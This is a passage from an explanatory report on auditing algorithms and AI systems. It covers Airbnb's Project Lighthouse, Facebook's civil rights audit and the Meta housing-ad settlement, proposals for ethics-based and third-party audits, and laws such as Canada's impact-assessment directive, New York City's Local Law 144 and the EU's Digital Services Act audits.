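| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 11 | 1 | Row deleted |

Even with the names removed, an employee who knew that guest 2 had one acceptance and two rejections could find that guest's row and see their race. Airbnb's software therefore averages the first two guests' rejections and deletes guest 5, so that each remaining row matches at least one other. This property is called k-anonymity, and real analyses can require larger groups of matching rows.

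An outside contractor then labels the photographs and first names by perceived race. Encryption prevents Airbnb from linking the contractor's copy back to the anonymised booking data. If every guest in a matching group were labelled Black, anyone who knew that a person was in the group would still know that person's label. The software therefore alters some labels so that each group has at least two different ones.

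Anonymisation makes the data less accurate. In the example, the overall acceptance rate falls from 74% to 55%, mainly because the software deletes the most successful guest. The loss is much smaller in large datasets. In simulations, anonymisation made the smallest change that Airbnb could reliably detect up to 20% larger, which a larger sample could offset. *Measuring Data Quality for Project Lighthouse* (Bloomston, Burke and colleagues, 2025) reports that Airbnb has since prepared to measure more parts of its service, and describes how the company checks that the anonymised data are still close enough to the original.

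The first results covered a random sample of 750,000 reservation requests from 2021. Black guests succeeded in booking 91.4% of the time and white guests 94.1%, the widest gap between any two groups. By 2023, success rates had risen for every group, to 94.8% for Black guests and 96.2% for white guests, according to Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024).

The gap in booking success between white and Black guests fell from 2.7 percentage points in 2021 to 1.4 in 2023, which Airbnb describes as a cut of nearly half. The relative difference in failure rates shrank less. In 2021, Black guests failed to book 8.6% of the time and white guests 5.9%, so Black guests were 46% more likely to fail. In 2023 they were still 37% more likely to fail.

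These rates reflect more than hosts' prejudice, which the Harvard experiment isolated. They include Instant Book, where the host makes no decision about the individual guest, and they don't compare guests with equal records. Black and Latino guests had fewer reviews than white and Asian guests, which made booking harder. This broader measure is useful to a company looking for problems to fix. Airbnb made reviews easier to earn, opened Instant Book to more guests and prompted hosts to answer pending requests. These changes can raise success rates even if no host becomes less prejudiced.

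Outside experts reviewed the method, including Latanya Sweeney, who had studied the arrest adverts, but the booking figures are Airbnb's own. In September 2026 the latest report on Airbnb's website was still its *2024 update* (2024), so the published figures stop at 2023. Complaints have continued, and hiding a guest's photograph does little if the guest's message reveals their race. In July 2026 Black Enterprise's *Atlanta Woman Sues Airbnb, After Alleged Denial To Rent* (2026) reported on a woman whose message to a host included the name of her company, which has a Black woman in its logo. She alleges that the host, whose listing advertised a "peaceful white neighborhood", never replied. Airbnb removed the host.

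### Facebook, 2018 to 2020

Facebook hired Murphy in May 2018, after civil rights groups and members of Congress pressed for an audit. One complaint, according to Michigan Public (2020), was that advertisers could target users by race. Murphy led the audit with Megan Cacace of Relman Colfax, the law firm that later monitored Upstart. The auditors consulted more than 100 organisations, whose concerns determined the audit's topics. They published three reports, in December 2018, mid-2019 and July 2020.

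*Facebook's Civil Rights Audit* (Murphy and Cacace, 2020) reports that Facebook assigned three employees to support the auditors full-time and more than 15 others part-time. The auditors also dealt directly with senior executives. The audit covered only the United States and the main Facebook app, leaving out Instagram and WhatsApp. When it began, Facebook had not committed to publishing anything and top management took little part, but both changed after pressure from advocates.

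The auditors credited Facebook with broader rules against voter suppression, a ban on praise for white nationalism and a plan to hire a vice president for civil rights. They most harshly criticised its decisions about speech. In 2019 Facebook said that it would continue to exempt politicians from its fact-checking programme. In May 2020 it left up three posts by President Trump. The auditors thought that all three "clearly violated" Facebook's policies, because two encouraged voter suppression by misleading people about postal ballots and the third spread violent speech, but Facebook disagreed. The auditors called such decisions "vexing and heartbreaking" and warned that they could obscure Facebook's progress elsewhere.

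The dispute was about what the rules meant and whether politicians should have to follow them, so an error rate could not have settled it. Murphy and Cacace knew the rules well, having urged Facebook to expand its policy on voter suppression. This also made them less like financial auditors, because they were judging how the company applied a policy they had helped to shape. Both had agreed to keep consulting for Facebook after the audit.

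Their treatment of algorithms was much less detailed. Facebook was piloting Fairness Flow, a tool that checks whether a model is equally accurate for different groups. Its staff had used it on a model that looked for political content during India's 2019 elections, to make sure the model worked across languages and regions. Product teams could also ask a small group of colleagues for advice on fairness. Both schemes were voluntary. Murphy and Cacace said they could not judge whether either worked, because the pilots were new and they did not have full access to the details. They recommended mandatory checks for every team that builds models.

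Facebook had not decided whether to estimate users' race, which it would need to do to test many of its systems for racial bias. It told the auditors that it was studying Airbnb's work on the problem. Two years later, the government's case over housing adverts forced it to decide.

### Housing adverts and the Meta settlement

An advertiser on Facebook chooses an eligible audience, and Facebook's software then selects which of those people see the advert. For example, a landlord advertising a flat might choose every adult in Chicago as the audience. If the software predicts that white users are more likely to click, it may show the advert mostly to them, even though the landlord excluded nobody.

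In March 2019 Facebook settled lawsuits over how advertisers chose their audiences. Advertisers of housing, jobs and credit could no longer target people by age, gender or ZIP code. In the same month, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development charged that Facebook also discriminated in delivering adverts, when it decided which users saw them. Murphy and Cacace reported in 2020 that the delivery issue was still unresolved, and that Facebook was meeting academics and other experts but with less urgency than civil rights groups felt.

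The Justice Department sued the company, by then called Meta, in June 2022 and settled within days. Meta paid $115,054, the most the Fair Housing Act allowed, and had to build a system to correct disparities in who saw housing adverts. Once enough people have seen an advert, the Variance Reduction System compares them with the eligible audience by sex and estimated race. It estimates race from surnames and addresses, a method also used in lending. If a group is underrepresented, the system adjusts how the advert competes for later viewers, then measures again.

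The variance is the difference in makeup between the audience eligible to see an advert and the audience that sees it. Suppose women make up 50% of the eligible audience and 58% of the people who see the advert. If variance is the share of views that would have to go to another group for the two audiences to match, it is 8%. If women made up 62% of the people who see the advert, it would be 12%.

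The Justice Department announced in January 2023 that, by the end of that year, the variance by sex had to be 10% or less for 91.7% of the housing adverts covered. For estimated race, the same limit applied to 81.0% of them, so nearly a fifth could still exceed it. The target also compares viewers only with the eligible audience, so an advert available only in a mostly white town could pass with mostly white viewers.

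The consultancy Guidehouse checked Meta's compliance with the settlement. Guidehouse states that Meta proposed it and the Justice Department consented. Guidehouse first assessed how Meta calculated the figures, then verified them for each reporting period. Meta had to provide any information Guidehouse needed for the check, and a federal court would settle any dispute over that information. According to the Justice Department's page on the case, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Guidehouse issued five reports between June 2023 and October 2024. The settlement's term ran to June 27, 2026.

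Murphy and Cacace had none of these powers. The settlement resulted from the housing department's charge rather than their report, but it dealt with a problem they had described and could not make Facebook fix. It was also much narrower than their audit and did not cover voting, hate speech or hiring. MediaPost reported in 2023 that Meta planned to extend the system to job and credit adverts, which the settlement did not require.

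### Racial equity audits and the retreat

After the police killing of George Floyd in 2020, unions and public pension funds began using shareholder votes to demand similar reviews, often called racial equity audits. These usually covered a company's workforce and business practices as well as its products. In 2021, about 44% of votes at Amazon favoured one. The next year, Amazon commissioned Loretta Lynch, a former attorney general, to audit how its policies affected hourly workers of different races. In 2022, Apple's shareholders approved a proposal for a civil rights audit with about 54% of the vote, although such votes are generally advisory. Alphabet, Google's parent company, published an audit by the law firm WilmerHale in 2023.

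Support for such proposals had weakened before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. He then ordered federal agencies to act against diversity programmes they considered illegal, including those at private companies. In February the Securities and Exchange Commission made it easier for companies to keep shareholder proposals off the ballot. Meta had ended its main diversity programmes in January, including its effort to buy from minority-owned suppliers, which Murphy and Cacace had specifically praised. That commitment was voluntary, but a court still supervised Meta's duty to correct housing adverts.

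The main criticism of civil rights audits is that the client chooses the auditor, can limit the scope and can ignore the findings. The auditor cannot compel anyone to hand over documents. A company can also point to the audit as proof of good faith, particularly if the auditor stays on as an adviser, as Murphy did at Airbnb.

Defenders can reply that these audits influenced decisions that no outside tester could have. Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer and the leader of its civil rights task force, wrote in *Making Progress on Civil Rights* (2020) that the process had had a "profound effect", though she had an obvious interest in saying so. Facebook's new rules on voting and Airbnb's permanent team are better evidence, because a study of refusal rates would not have told either company what to change. Rashad Robinson, then president of Color Of Change, praised Airbnb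 in 2022 but said that racial audits work as long as companies make the changes needed to address what the audits expose.

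## Ethics-based auditing and researchers' calls for third-party audits

Murphy and Cacace could compare Facebook's decisions with its written policies, but most of what companies promised about AI in those years was much vaguer. *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Mökander, Morley and colleagues, 2021) reports that more than 75 companies, governments and other organisations had published ethical guidelines for AI by 2019. The guidelines broadly shared the principles that AI should do good, avoid harm, respect people's autonomy, treat them justly and be explicable. A lender could endorse all of these principles without changing its credit model, and nobody outside the company could show that it had broken a promise.

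Software developers told interviewers that ethics mattered in principle but seemed remote from their daily work. Mökander and colleagues also warned of "ethics shopping", in which a company picks whichever principles justify what it already does.

Two groups of researchers proposed audits as a partial solution. A group at Oxford wanted auditors to assess companies directly against ethical principles. A larger group, whose leaders included OpenAI employees, wanted companies to make narrower claims that outsiders could check.

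### Ethics-based auditing at AstraZeneca

In ethics-based auditing, an auditor follows a set procedure to assess whether the past or present behaviour of a person, department or technical system is consistent with stated principles or norms. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) had defined auditing in nearly the same words, but it also included consistency with regulations. The Oxford group left regulations out because their method concerns what a company ought to do beyond what the law requires.

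A company undergoing an ethics-based audit can adopt a published set of principles, such as the OECD's, or write its own. The auditor can be an outside firm or an in-house unit, if the unit is independent of the managers whose work it examines. The audit need not produce a certificate. Mökander and colleagues wanted it to show developers and managers which values their systems contained and let them decide how to respond.

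In *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, Mökander and Floridi (2022) followed the pharmaceutical company AstraZeneca for 12 months as it prepared for and went through an ethics-based audit. The company had published five principles in November 2020. Staff then rewrote each one as more concrete commitments and compiled an online playbook for developers. They also set up a service to advise colleagues and a board to review high-risk uses of AI.

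In late 2021 an outside professional services firm audited how AstraZeneca governed AI overall and looked closely at selected projects. The auditors read sample documents and interviewed managers and developers, asking open questions such as what evidence could show that a system was fair. They did not test any model or review its code in detail. One employee said they did not see what the process had to do with AI.

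AstraZeneca struggled to decide which systems its principles covered. Its internal auditors feared that a narrow definition of AI would miss risks, while some statisticians and managers feared a broad one would add paperwork to long-established methods. The company settled for a list of examples. The rules did not apply to a t-test, a standard statistical comparison, when a researcher ran it during data analysis, but they did apply to an automated test that assigned patients to different arms of a clinical trial.

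This was a sensible way to start, but it left the company without a full inventory of its AI systems. The auditors therefore relied on the business to choose which projects they examined, so a favourable finding would be weak evidence about the company's other projects.

Each business area also ran its own AI governance and understood risk differently. Researchers tended to think of harm to patients, while sales staff thought of money and contracts. Some AI systems came from outside suppliers, and when the auditors discussed the training data for one of them, an employee said they had asked for the data without success. During the audit, a year after AstraZeneca published its principles, parts of the company still did not know about the document that spelled them out.

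The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 hours of work, equivalent to three or four people working full-time. About four more full-time staff had worked on AI governance through 2020 and 2021. Mökander and Floridi describe the audit as relatively light-touch, and technical tests would have taken more work. The approaching audit prompted managers to discuss the principles with their teams and set up ways to show that they followed them.

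Mökander and Floridi did not measure whether AstraZeneca's systems became fairer or safer. AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctorate. A companion paper, *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance* (2024), reports that the company got valuable feedback from the audit, but members of AstraZeneca's data office helped write the paper.

### Verifiable claims

Brundage and colleagues, a group of 59 people from AI companies, universities and research institutes, pointed out that passengers trust an aircraft because of the technology, laws and institutions that keep flying safe, not because its manufacturer talks about safety. The group wanted something similar for AI.

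They asked developers to make "verifiable claims", meaning statements that could be false and that people can test against evidence. For example, a developer might claim that no employee can read a customer's conversations without leaving a record. An auditor can check this by inspecting the permissions and logs, whereas a claim to take privacy seriously is too vague to test. The group made ten recommendations for making verifiable claims easier to check.

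| Type | Mechanism | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional | Third-party audits | A task force should study how to conduct and fund them |
| Institutional | Red team exercises | Developers should look for risks in their own systems and share their methods |
| Institutional | Bias and safety bounties | Developers should try paying outsiders who find faults |
| Institutional | Incident sharing | Developers should disclose more cases of harmful or unexpected behaviour |
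| Software | Audit trails | Standards bodies should set record-keeping requirements for safety-critical systems |
| Software | Interpretability | Developers and funders should support research into how models work, to help auditors |
| Software | Privacy-preserving machine learning | Developers should share tools and measure them against common standards |
| Hardware | Secure hardware | Industry and academics should develop security features for AI chips |
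| Hardware | Compute measurement | At least one laboratory should measure a project's computing power in detail |
| Hardware | Computing power for academics | Governments should fund it so that researchers can check industry's claims |

Developers have good reasons to keep information such as trade secrets and personal data private, but they can also use those reasons to avoid scrutiny. A third-party auditor could inspect this information under secure conditions and report publicly whether the developer's claims were accurate. Brundage and colleagues left open whether the auditor should be a private organisation or a public body with the power to impose penalties. To pay for audits, they suggested a "regulatory market", in which a government sets the outcomes it wants and private bodies compete to design the checks.

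A red team imitates an attacker to find weaknesses in an organisation or its systems. Brundage and colleagues wanted red teamers from different AI companies to work together, although companies might hesitate to show their products to rivals. They also proposed bounties for people who reported bias and safety problems, like those software companies already offered for reporting security holes. A developer may not know how to remove a bias, so the group suggested that some bounties should pay for reports even when no fix was ready.

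Companies adopted some of the ideas they could carry out on their own terms. In 2021, Twitter gave contestants at the hacker conference DEF CON the code for the program that cropped users' photos, and offered cash prizes for demonstrating bias in it. By 2023, AI developers had begun to use red teams, though not always in a structured or fully transparent way, according to *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023).

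The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, had already started a database of AI incidents when the 2020 report came out. Volunteers and contractors collected cases from public sources, so the database did not depend on developers to report their own failures, but it could not include failures they kept secret. Independent audits made less progress, and in 2026 Brundage was still proposing ways for frontier developers to arrange them.

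*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) set out a procedure for a company's own staff to audit a product before its release. They would define the scope, map the people involved, collect documents, test the system and reflect on the results. Such auditors can catch faults early, but they depend on their employer. Timnit Gebru, who had also worked on *Gender Shades*, and Margaret Mitchell both helped write the paper. They had lost their jobs at Google by early 2021, after a dispute over another paper, which criticised large language models. Google said that Gebru had resigned and that Mitchell had broken its rules.

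### The case for outsiders

Gregory Falco and colleagues argued in 2021 that independent audits were a practical way to make highly automated systems such as self-driving cars trustworthy. Auditors would check that the operator had assessed the risks in advance, that the system kept a record of its operation and that it followed local law.

In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) studied what makes outside audits work. They compared 13 audit schemes in other fields, including nursing homes and organic food, and reviewed research on how such schemes perform.

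Raji and colleagues' evidence is strongest on how auditors are paid. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors were more accurate when a common fund paid them than when the firm they audited did. Car owners who can choose their own inspector tend to pick a lenient one. The researchers therefore saw significant benefits in letting a regulator or accreditation body choose AI auditors, or in paying them from a central fund. They also proposed a board to supervise auditors, like the one Congress created for financial auditors after Enron collapsed.

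Raji and colleagues considered lack of access the most serious weakness of AI audits. The consultancy that audited HireVue, for example, reviewed documentation for only one of the company's assessments and did not independently evaluate its data or models. Third-party auditors in the other fields always had some access to confidential information, so the researchers did not accept trade secrets as a reason to refuse it. The US standards agency NIST already tested face recognition software through a controlled interface that protected the companies' models.

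Accreditation would set standards for auditors' training and conduct. In one study, food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. In a randomised trial, training and peer review made inspections more consistent. Raji and colleagues preferred accreditation to government licensing because licensing might shrink the supply of auditors just as demand was growing. They wanted accreditation to be open to journalists, law firms and public interest groups as well as academics.

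To help auditors decide where to look, they proposed a national system for people to report harm from algorithms. Complaints about nursing homes, for instance, predict how the homes perform at later inspections. But people in poorer neighbourhoods are less likely to complain to city hotlines, so a regulator that relied on complaints alone might overlook them.

### What auditors reported

Practitioners did not agree with all of these proposals. *Who Audits the Auditors?*, by Sasha Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, drew on ten interviews and 152 survey responses. The researchers had listed 438 people at 189 organisations whose work involved algorithm audits or was directly relevant to them. Only 56 respondents had personally taken part in an audit, and most respondents were in the United States, so the survey's percentages are a rough guide.

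| Finding | Result |
|---|---|
| Respondents who wanted the law to require audits, at least for high-stakes systems | 95% |
| Respondents who wanted the law to require disclosure of at least the key results | 82% |
| Practitioners who used a standard framework and set of tools | 7% |
| Auditors who shared a link to audit results when asked | 4 of 43 |
| Auditors who lacked a commitment from the organisation to fix problems within a set time | 28 of 43 (65%) |
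| Auditors who had recommended changes that the organisation did not make | 80% |

No first-party auditor reported lacking necessary access to data or technical details, whereas 58% of second-party and 50% of third-party auditors did. The second- and third-party groups had only 16 and 11 members, but the pattern supports Raji and colleagues' concern about access.

Survey respondents gave less support to the researchers' other proposals. They ranked systematic incident reporting third out of 13 possible regulations, but accreditation of auditors was among the three least popular. Costanza-Chock and her colleagues acknowledged that accreditation could become a rubber stamp or shut out journalists and community groups. They still recommended that policymakers consider it, because many auditors doubted the rigour of their peers.

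### Three layers for language models

Until then, auditors had mostly examined particular products, such as a hiring tool or a program that scores defendants. But with large language models, one company trains the model and many others build products on it. An auditor of the model cannot foresee every product, and an auditor of one product may not be able to see how the developer chose the training data. Mökander and colleagues therefore proposed combining independent governance, model and application audits, with the results of each informing the others.

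For the vendor that built its résumé screener on a rented language model, the audits would fit together as follows:

- **Governance auditors** examine the developer's quality controls, incentives and division of responsibilities. They also check that it has a plan for monitoring the model after release. Their findings help the model auditors understand how the developer built the model.
- **Model auditors** examine the training data and test the model before its release. If they find that it misjudges foreign qualifications, they report this to the developer, which can try to fix the problem, and to companies such as the vendor.
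- **Application auditors** check whether the finished screener complies with employment law, looking particularly at the weakness that the model auditors found. They continue to monitor it in use, and their findings help the developer to improve its procedures.

Only the application auditors would mainly check compliance. Few standards for language models existed in 2023, so auditors at the other two levels would ask open-ended questions about risk. Lam and colleagues think an audit must end in something like a pass or a fail, so they might call much of this work assessment rather than auditing.

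The scheme connects the older audits of products with later audits of the companies that train the most capable models. Sweeney's study of arrest adverts and ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS examined applications, while frontier audits mainly concern models and governance. Mökander and colleagues could already cite support from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who had written that efforts like OpenAI's should "submit to independent audits before releasing new systems".

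But the scheme leaves out testing without the developer's permission, the method behind much of the earlier work. Mökander and colleagues argue that audits are most effective when developers cooperate, and every step of their procedure requires the developer or vendor to give the auditor access. A newsroom that tested the résumé screener without permission would fall outside the scheme, even if it found the most serious fault.

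Mökander and colleagues acknowledge other limits to the scheme. An audit cannot show that a model is ethical in any universal sense, because definitions of fairness conflict and people disagree about what counts as hate speech or disinformation. Programmers may keep retraining an openly available model after its release, which makes it hard to decide when to audit it. The scheme also does not settle who should conduct the audits or how to make companies act on them, two questions central to *Outsider Oversight*.

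### Can principles serve as audit criteria?

The main objection to ethics-based auditing is that an audit without a binding standard certifies nothing. Raji and colleagues compare AI ethics with the environmental, social and governance (ESG) criteria that investors use to judge companies. Both are so broad that a certificate can become "cheap talk". When the US securities regulator issued guidance on reporting climate risks, some companies published detailed emissions figures, some used boilerplate and some disclosed nothing. *All that glitters is not gold* (Rees and Müller, 2022) similarly concludes that ethical guidelines for AI need a measurable component.

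AstraZeneca's principle of fairness shows why a promise to try is hard to audit. The company promised to "endeavour to use robust, inclusive datasets". If an auditor found that a dataset left out most older patients, AstraZeneca could reply that it had endeavoured to include them.

Defenders can answer that ethics-based auditing does not claim to certify anything and that a lawful system can still treat people badly. Brundage and colleagues add that published principles are useful because the developer has accepted them as appropriate criteria for judging its behaviour.

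People in this dispute tend to confuse whether a standard is binding with whether it is precise. Pymetrics voluntarily claimed that its tests blocked models that violated the four-fifths rule, and auditors could check that claim. The proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 would have been binding, but Raji and colleagues complained that its definitions gave auditors little idea of what performance to expect. Auditors need a precise standard to reach a verdict, so principles can serve as criteria once someone has turned them into specific commitments. It therefore goes too far to say that a voluntary audit establishes nothing.

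The critics have a stronger case about what happens after an audit. Most of the auditors in the 2022 survey had no promise that anyone would fix the problems they found. A company can also withdraw a commitment that it wrote itself. Google's 2018 principles ruled out building AI for weapons, a pledge specific enough for an auditor to check against the company's contracts, but Google removed it in February 2025.

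Binding law would make commitments harder to withdraw, but someone would still have to turn the law into audit procedures. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* expects established auditing firms, standards bodies and investors to shape much of that process. *Addressing the regulatory gap* therefore argues that audits by researchers and civil society groups remain vital even where the law requires companies to have their systems checked.

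## Laws and bills on impact assessments, bias audits and platform audits

In 2017 James Vacca, a member of the New York City Council, introduced a bill that would have let anyone test the algorithms that city agencies used to target services, impose penalties or police people. Each agency would have had to publish its source code, run data sets submitted by the public through its algorithm and return the results, according to the Privacy Research Group's *New York City Council Hearing on Algorithmic Transparency Bill* (2017). The NYCLU, the American Civil Liberties Union's New York affiliate, urged the council to pass the bill.

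The testing duty would probably have been more useful than the source code, because it would have let a New Yorker enter the details of a made-up benefit claimant, change one characteristic and compare the two results. Lighthouse Reports later had to obtain Rotterdam's fraud model to run this kind of test.

In December 2017 the council passed a version without either duty. It set up a task force to study how city agencies used algorithms, according to InfoQ's *New York Creates Task Force to Examine Automated Decision Making* (2018). The computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich, who became a member, said in a talk that the task force had to propose ways for people to get explanations of automated decisions, for the city to check its systems for discrimination and for the public to assess how the systems worked.

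Some members of the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force complained in 2019 that the city would not tell them which systems it used. The task force (2019) published its report that November. Critics responded with a shadow report, the AI Now Institute's *Confronting Black Boxes* (2019), which included recommendations for particular city agencies.

AI Now, a research institute in New York, had already urged the city's future task force to have agencies assess the effects of their automated systems, in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2018), published that February. Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) set out the steps in a longer report that April, also titled *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*. If a city wanted software that ranks welfare recipients by their risk of fraud, for example, the welfare agency would review the software before acquiring it and tell the public about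 it. People could then comment on the plans, and would have a further period to challenge the agency if it had not dealt with their concerns. The agency would have to renew the assessment later.

The Institute for the Future of Work's *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* explains that the agency would write the assessment itself but would also have to give outside researchers a way to examine the system. Most of the laws and bills that followed kept the self-assessment by the agency or company but dropped or weakened the requirement to give outsiders access.

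### Canada's questionnaire

In 2019, the Canadian government adopted its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which requires federal departments to carry out impact assessments for automated decisions that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The directive can also cover software that only supports an official's decision, according to the government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

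Before a department starts using a system, it fills in a questionnaire about the system's design, algorithm, data, type of decision and likely impact. The tool adds up the weights assigned to the answers, converts the total to a percentage and uses that to assign one of four impact levels. The levels reflect how long a decision's effects last and whether they are reversible. Higher levels bring stricter duties, two of which are shown in the table.

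| Impact level | Typical effect of a decision | Outside experts who must review the system | Must a person make the final decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brief and reversible | None | No |
| 2 | Short-term and probably reversible | At least one | No |
| 3 | Continuing and hard to reverse | At least one | Yes |
| 4 | Permanent and irreversible | At least two | Yes |

Complying with these duties does not lower a system's level. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* explains that a level 3 system stays at level 3 even after the department puts an official in charge of the final decision, and that only a new assessment can change the level. The department must publish the assessment results and update them on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

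This is an improvement on a statement of principles because anyone can read the assessment and ask whether the department has done what its level requires. But the senior official responsible for a programme is also responsible for assessing its software, and an official who underestimates the impact ends up with fewer duties. Departments also choose their own peer reviewers, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The directive has no equivalent of AI Now's public comment period.

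*Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* describes the Canadian tool as a checklist-style impact assessment. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Phase 1 of Stakeholder Engagement on the 3rd Review of the DADM*, people the government consulted in its third review of the directive asked for a public register of automated systems, stronger oversight, and assessments that were better and easier to find. They also wanted the government to examine whether the existing requirements worked.

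### The Algorithmic Accountability Act

In the United States, the proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act would impose a similar duty on companies. Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Yvette Clarke first introduced it in 2019 and have reintroduced it several times, most recently in 2025.

The 2019 bill would have required large companies and data brokers to assess their high-risk automated systems for accuracy, fairness, bias, privacy and security, and to consult independent auditors and other outside experts if reasonably possible. The company alone would have decided whether to publish the results. A hiring vendor that found a serious bias in its own résumé screener could therefore have judged for itself whether it had fixed the problem and kept the finding private.

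From 2022 the bill's sponsors gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, a much larger role. The 2025 version would require companies to send the FTC a standardised summary of each assessment, and the FTC would publish some of that information in a database, according to Congress.wiki's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025). State attorneys general could sue. According to PolicyRisk's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025*, the bill would cover businesses with more than $50 million in annual receipts, among others, and require them to document their data sources, tests and any differences in performance between groups.

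The bill's disclosure requirements became stronger between these versions, without a similar change in its requirements for independent review. Since 2022 the bill has called for companies to consult people outside the company where possible, and independent auditing is only one of the ways to do so. A company could comply without hiring an auditor, and it would keep the full assessment in its own files.

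All 31 sponsors of the 2025 House bill are Democrats. LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025) lists no action since the bill was referred to committee that September, and the Senate version has also stayed in committee.

### Why lawmakers settled for self-assessment

Timing is part of the explanation, because an impact assessment is supposed to influence a system before anyone uses it. At that stage an outsider has no callbacks, loan decisions or arrests to count, but the developer has the design documents and can still change the product.

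The lack of standards was probably a bigger obstacle. Auditors could check an adverse impact ratio, but they had no agreed method for deciding whether a company had adequately considered its software's effects on society. Lawmakers who wanted to cover hiring, housing, credit and health care in one bill could not supply a separate test for each, but they could ask every company to describe its risks and how it was addressing them. Companies also prefer self-assessment because it costs less than an audit and keeps trade secrets private.

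A law can require a company to write the assessment and an independent auditor to examine it, as the European Union did for online platforms. Without the auditor, the company decides which systems to include, which risks count as serious and when it has done enough.

In May 2024 Colorado passed the first broad American law on high-risk AI systems, but it later abandoned the law's requirements. Developers and users of these systems would have had a duty to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Businesses using them would also have had to run risk-management programmes and carry out impact assessments, which the state attorney general could have asked to see. The law relied on self-assessment and did not require an independent audit.

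Legislators postponed the start of the Colorado AI Act from February to June 30, 2026. The law then faced a federal lawsuit, and Colorado's attorney general said he would not enforce it that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14, 2026. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to mounting concern about overregulation, including the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws. Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored both laws, told CBS News (2026) that the first had been "pretty aggressive" and that he may have been "a little bit ahead of my time".

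The new law drops the impact assessments and, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), also removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The remaining requirements mostly concern individual decisions. Businesses must tell people when an automated tool materially influences an important decision about them, keep records and provide for human review. The law does not require anyone to check whether a tool rejects one group of applicants more often than another.

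Colorado's replacement law applies to decisions from January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). Colorado therefore never enforced the original law's requirement for impact assessments.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City took the opposite course with Local Law 144, which it began to enforce in July 2023. The law covers only hiring and promotion tools and requires little more than one calculation, but an independent auditor has to do it every year. The auditor calculates an adverse impact ratio for each racial or gender group, using the share of the group that scores above the median if the tool scores candidates. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an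 employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18 and notices to applicants from only 13. The others were not necessarily breaking the law, which applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer has ignored the law, concluded that it does not apply or never used such a tool. The study calls this null compliance.

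By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) could find only 44 reports to analyse. Three firms produced more than half of the published audits, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*. One of the three was BABL AI, whose researchers proposed the criterion audit.

The city did little to find violations. State auditors called its enforcement "ineffective" and criticised its handling of complaints and the accuracy of its reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). AI Audits USA reports that the city had flagged one problem among 32 companies, while the state auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

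### Platform audits under Article 37

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) combines self-assessment with an independent audit. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Articles 34 and 35 require these services to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children and elections. Other articles require them, for example, to explain their recommendation algorithms and to answer people who report illegal posts.

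Under Article 37, each service must hire an independent auditor at least once a year to check whether it has met these obligations. According to *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025), the auditor must have the expertise to audit algorithms, and the company must provide all relevant data. If the auditor's opinion is not positive, they must recommend specific measures. The company then has a month to write an implementation report explaining how it will carry out each recommendation or justifying its refusal and proposing an alternative. The reports become public, with confidential passages removed.

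The European Commission's Delegated Regulation 2024/436 sets detailed rules for conducting the audits. Auditors must work to the standard of reasonable assurance, state which criteria they used for each obligation, and test algorithms when they have reasonable doubts about compliance.

Auditors can test a company's controls or check the results directly. For example, a platform must tell people who report illegal content what it decided. To test the controls, an auditor would examine how the software generates these notices and whether staff catch failures. A direct, or "substantive", test would take a sample of past reports and check whether each person received a notice in time. In the first round of audits, auditors used substantive tests, alone or with tests of controls, for 79.5% of their procedures, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025).

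For each obligation the auditor reaches one of four conclusions:

- **Positive:** the company complied.
- **Positive with comments:** the company complied, but the auditor recommends improvements or notes a qualification about the criteria.
- **Negative:** the company did not comply.
- **Disclaimer of opinion:** the auditor could not get enough evidence to decide.

The auditor also gives an overall opinion, and one failed obligation is generally enough to make it negative.

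### The results so far

Companies published the first round of DSA audits in late 2024 and the second in late 2025. The figures below come from KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). KPMG carries out DSA audits, so it is partly describing its own work.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Services with published audits | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 16 | 19 |
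| Overall opinion positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
| Overall opinion positive | 0 | 1 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
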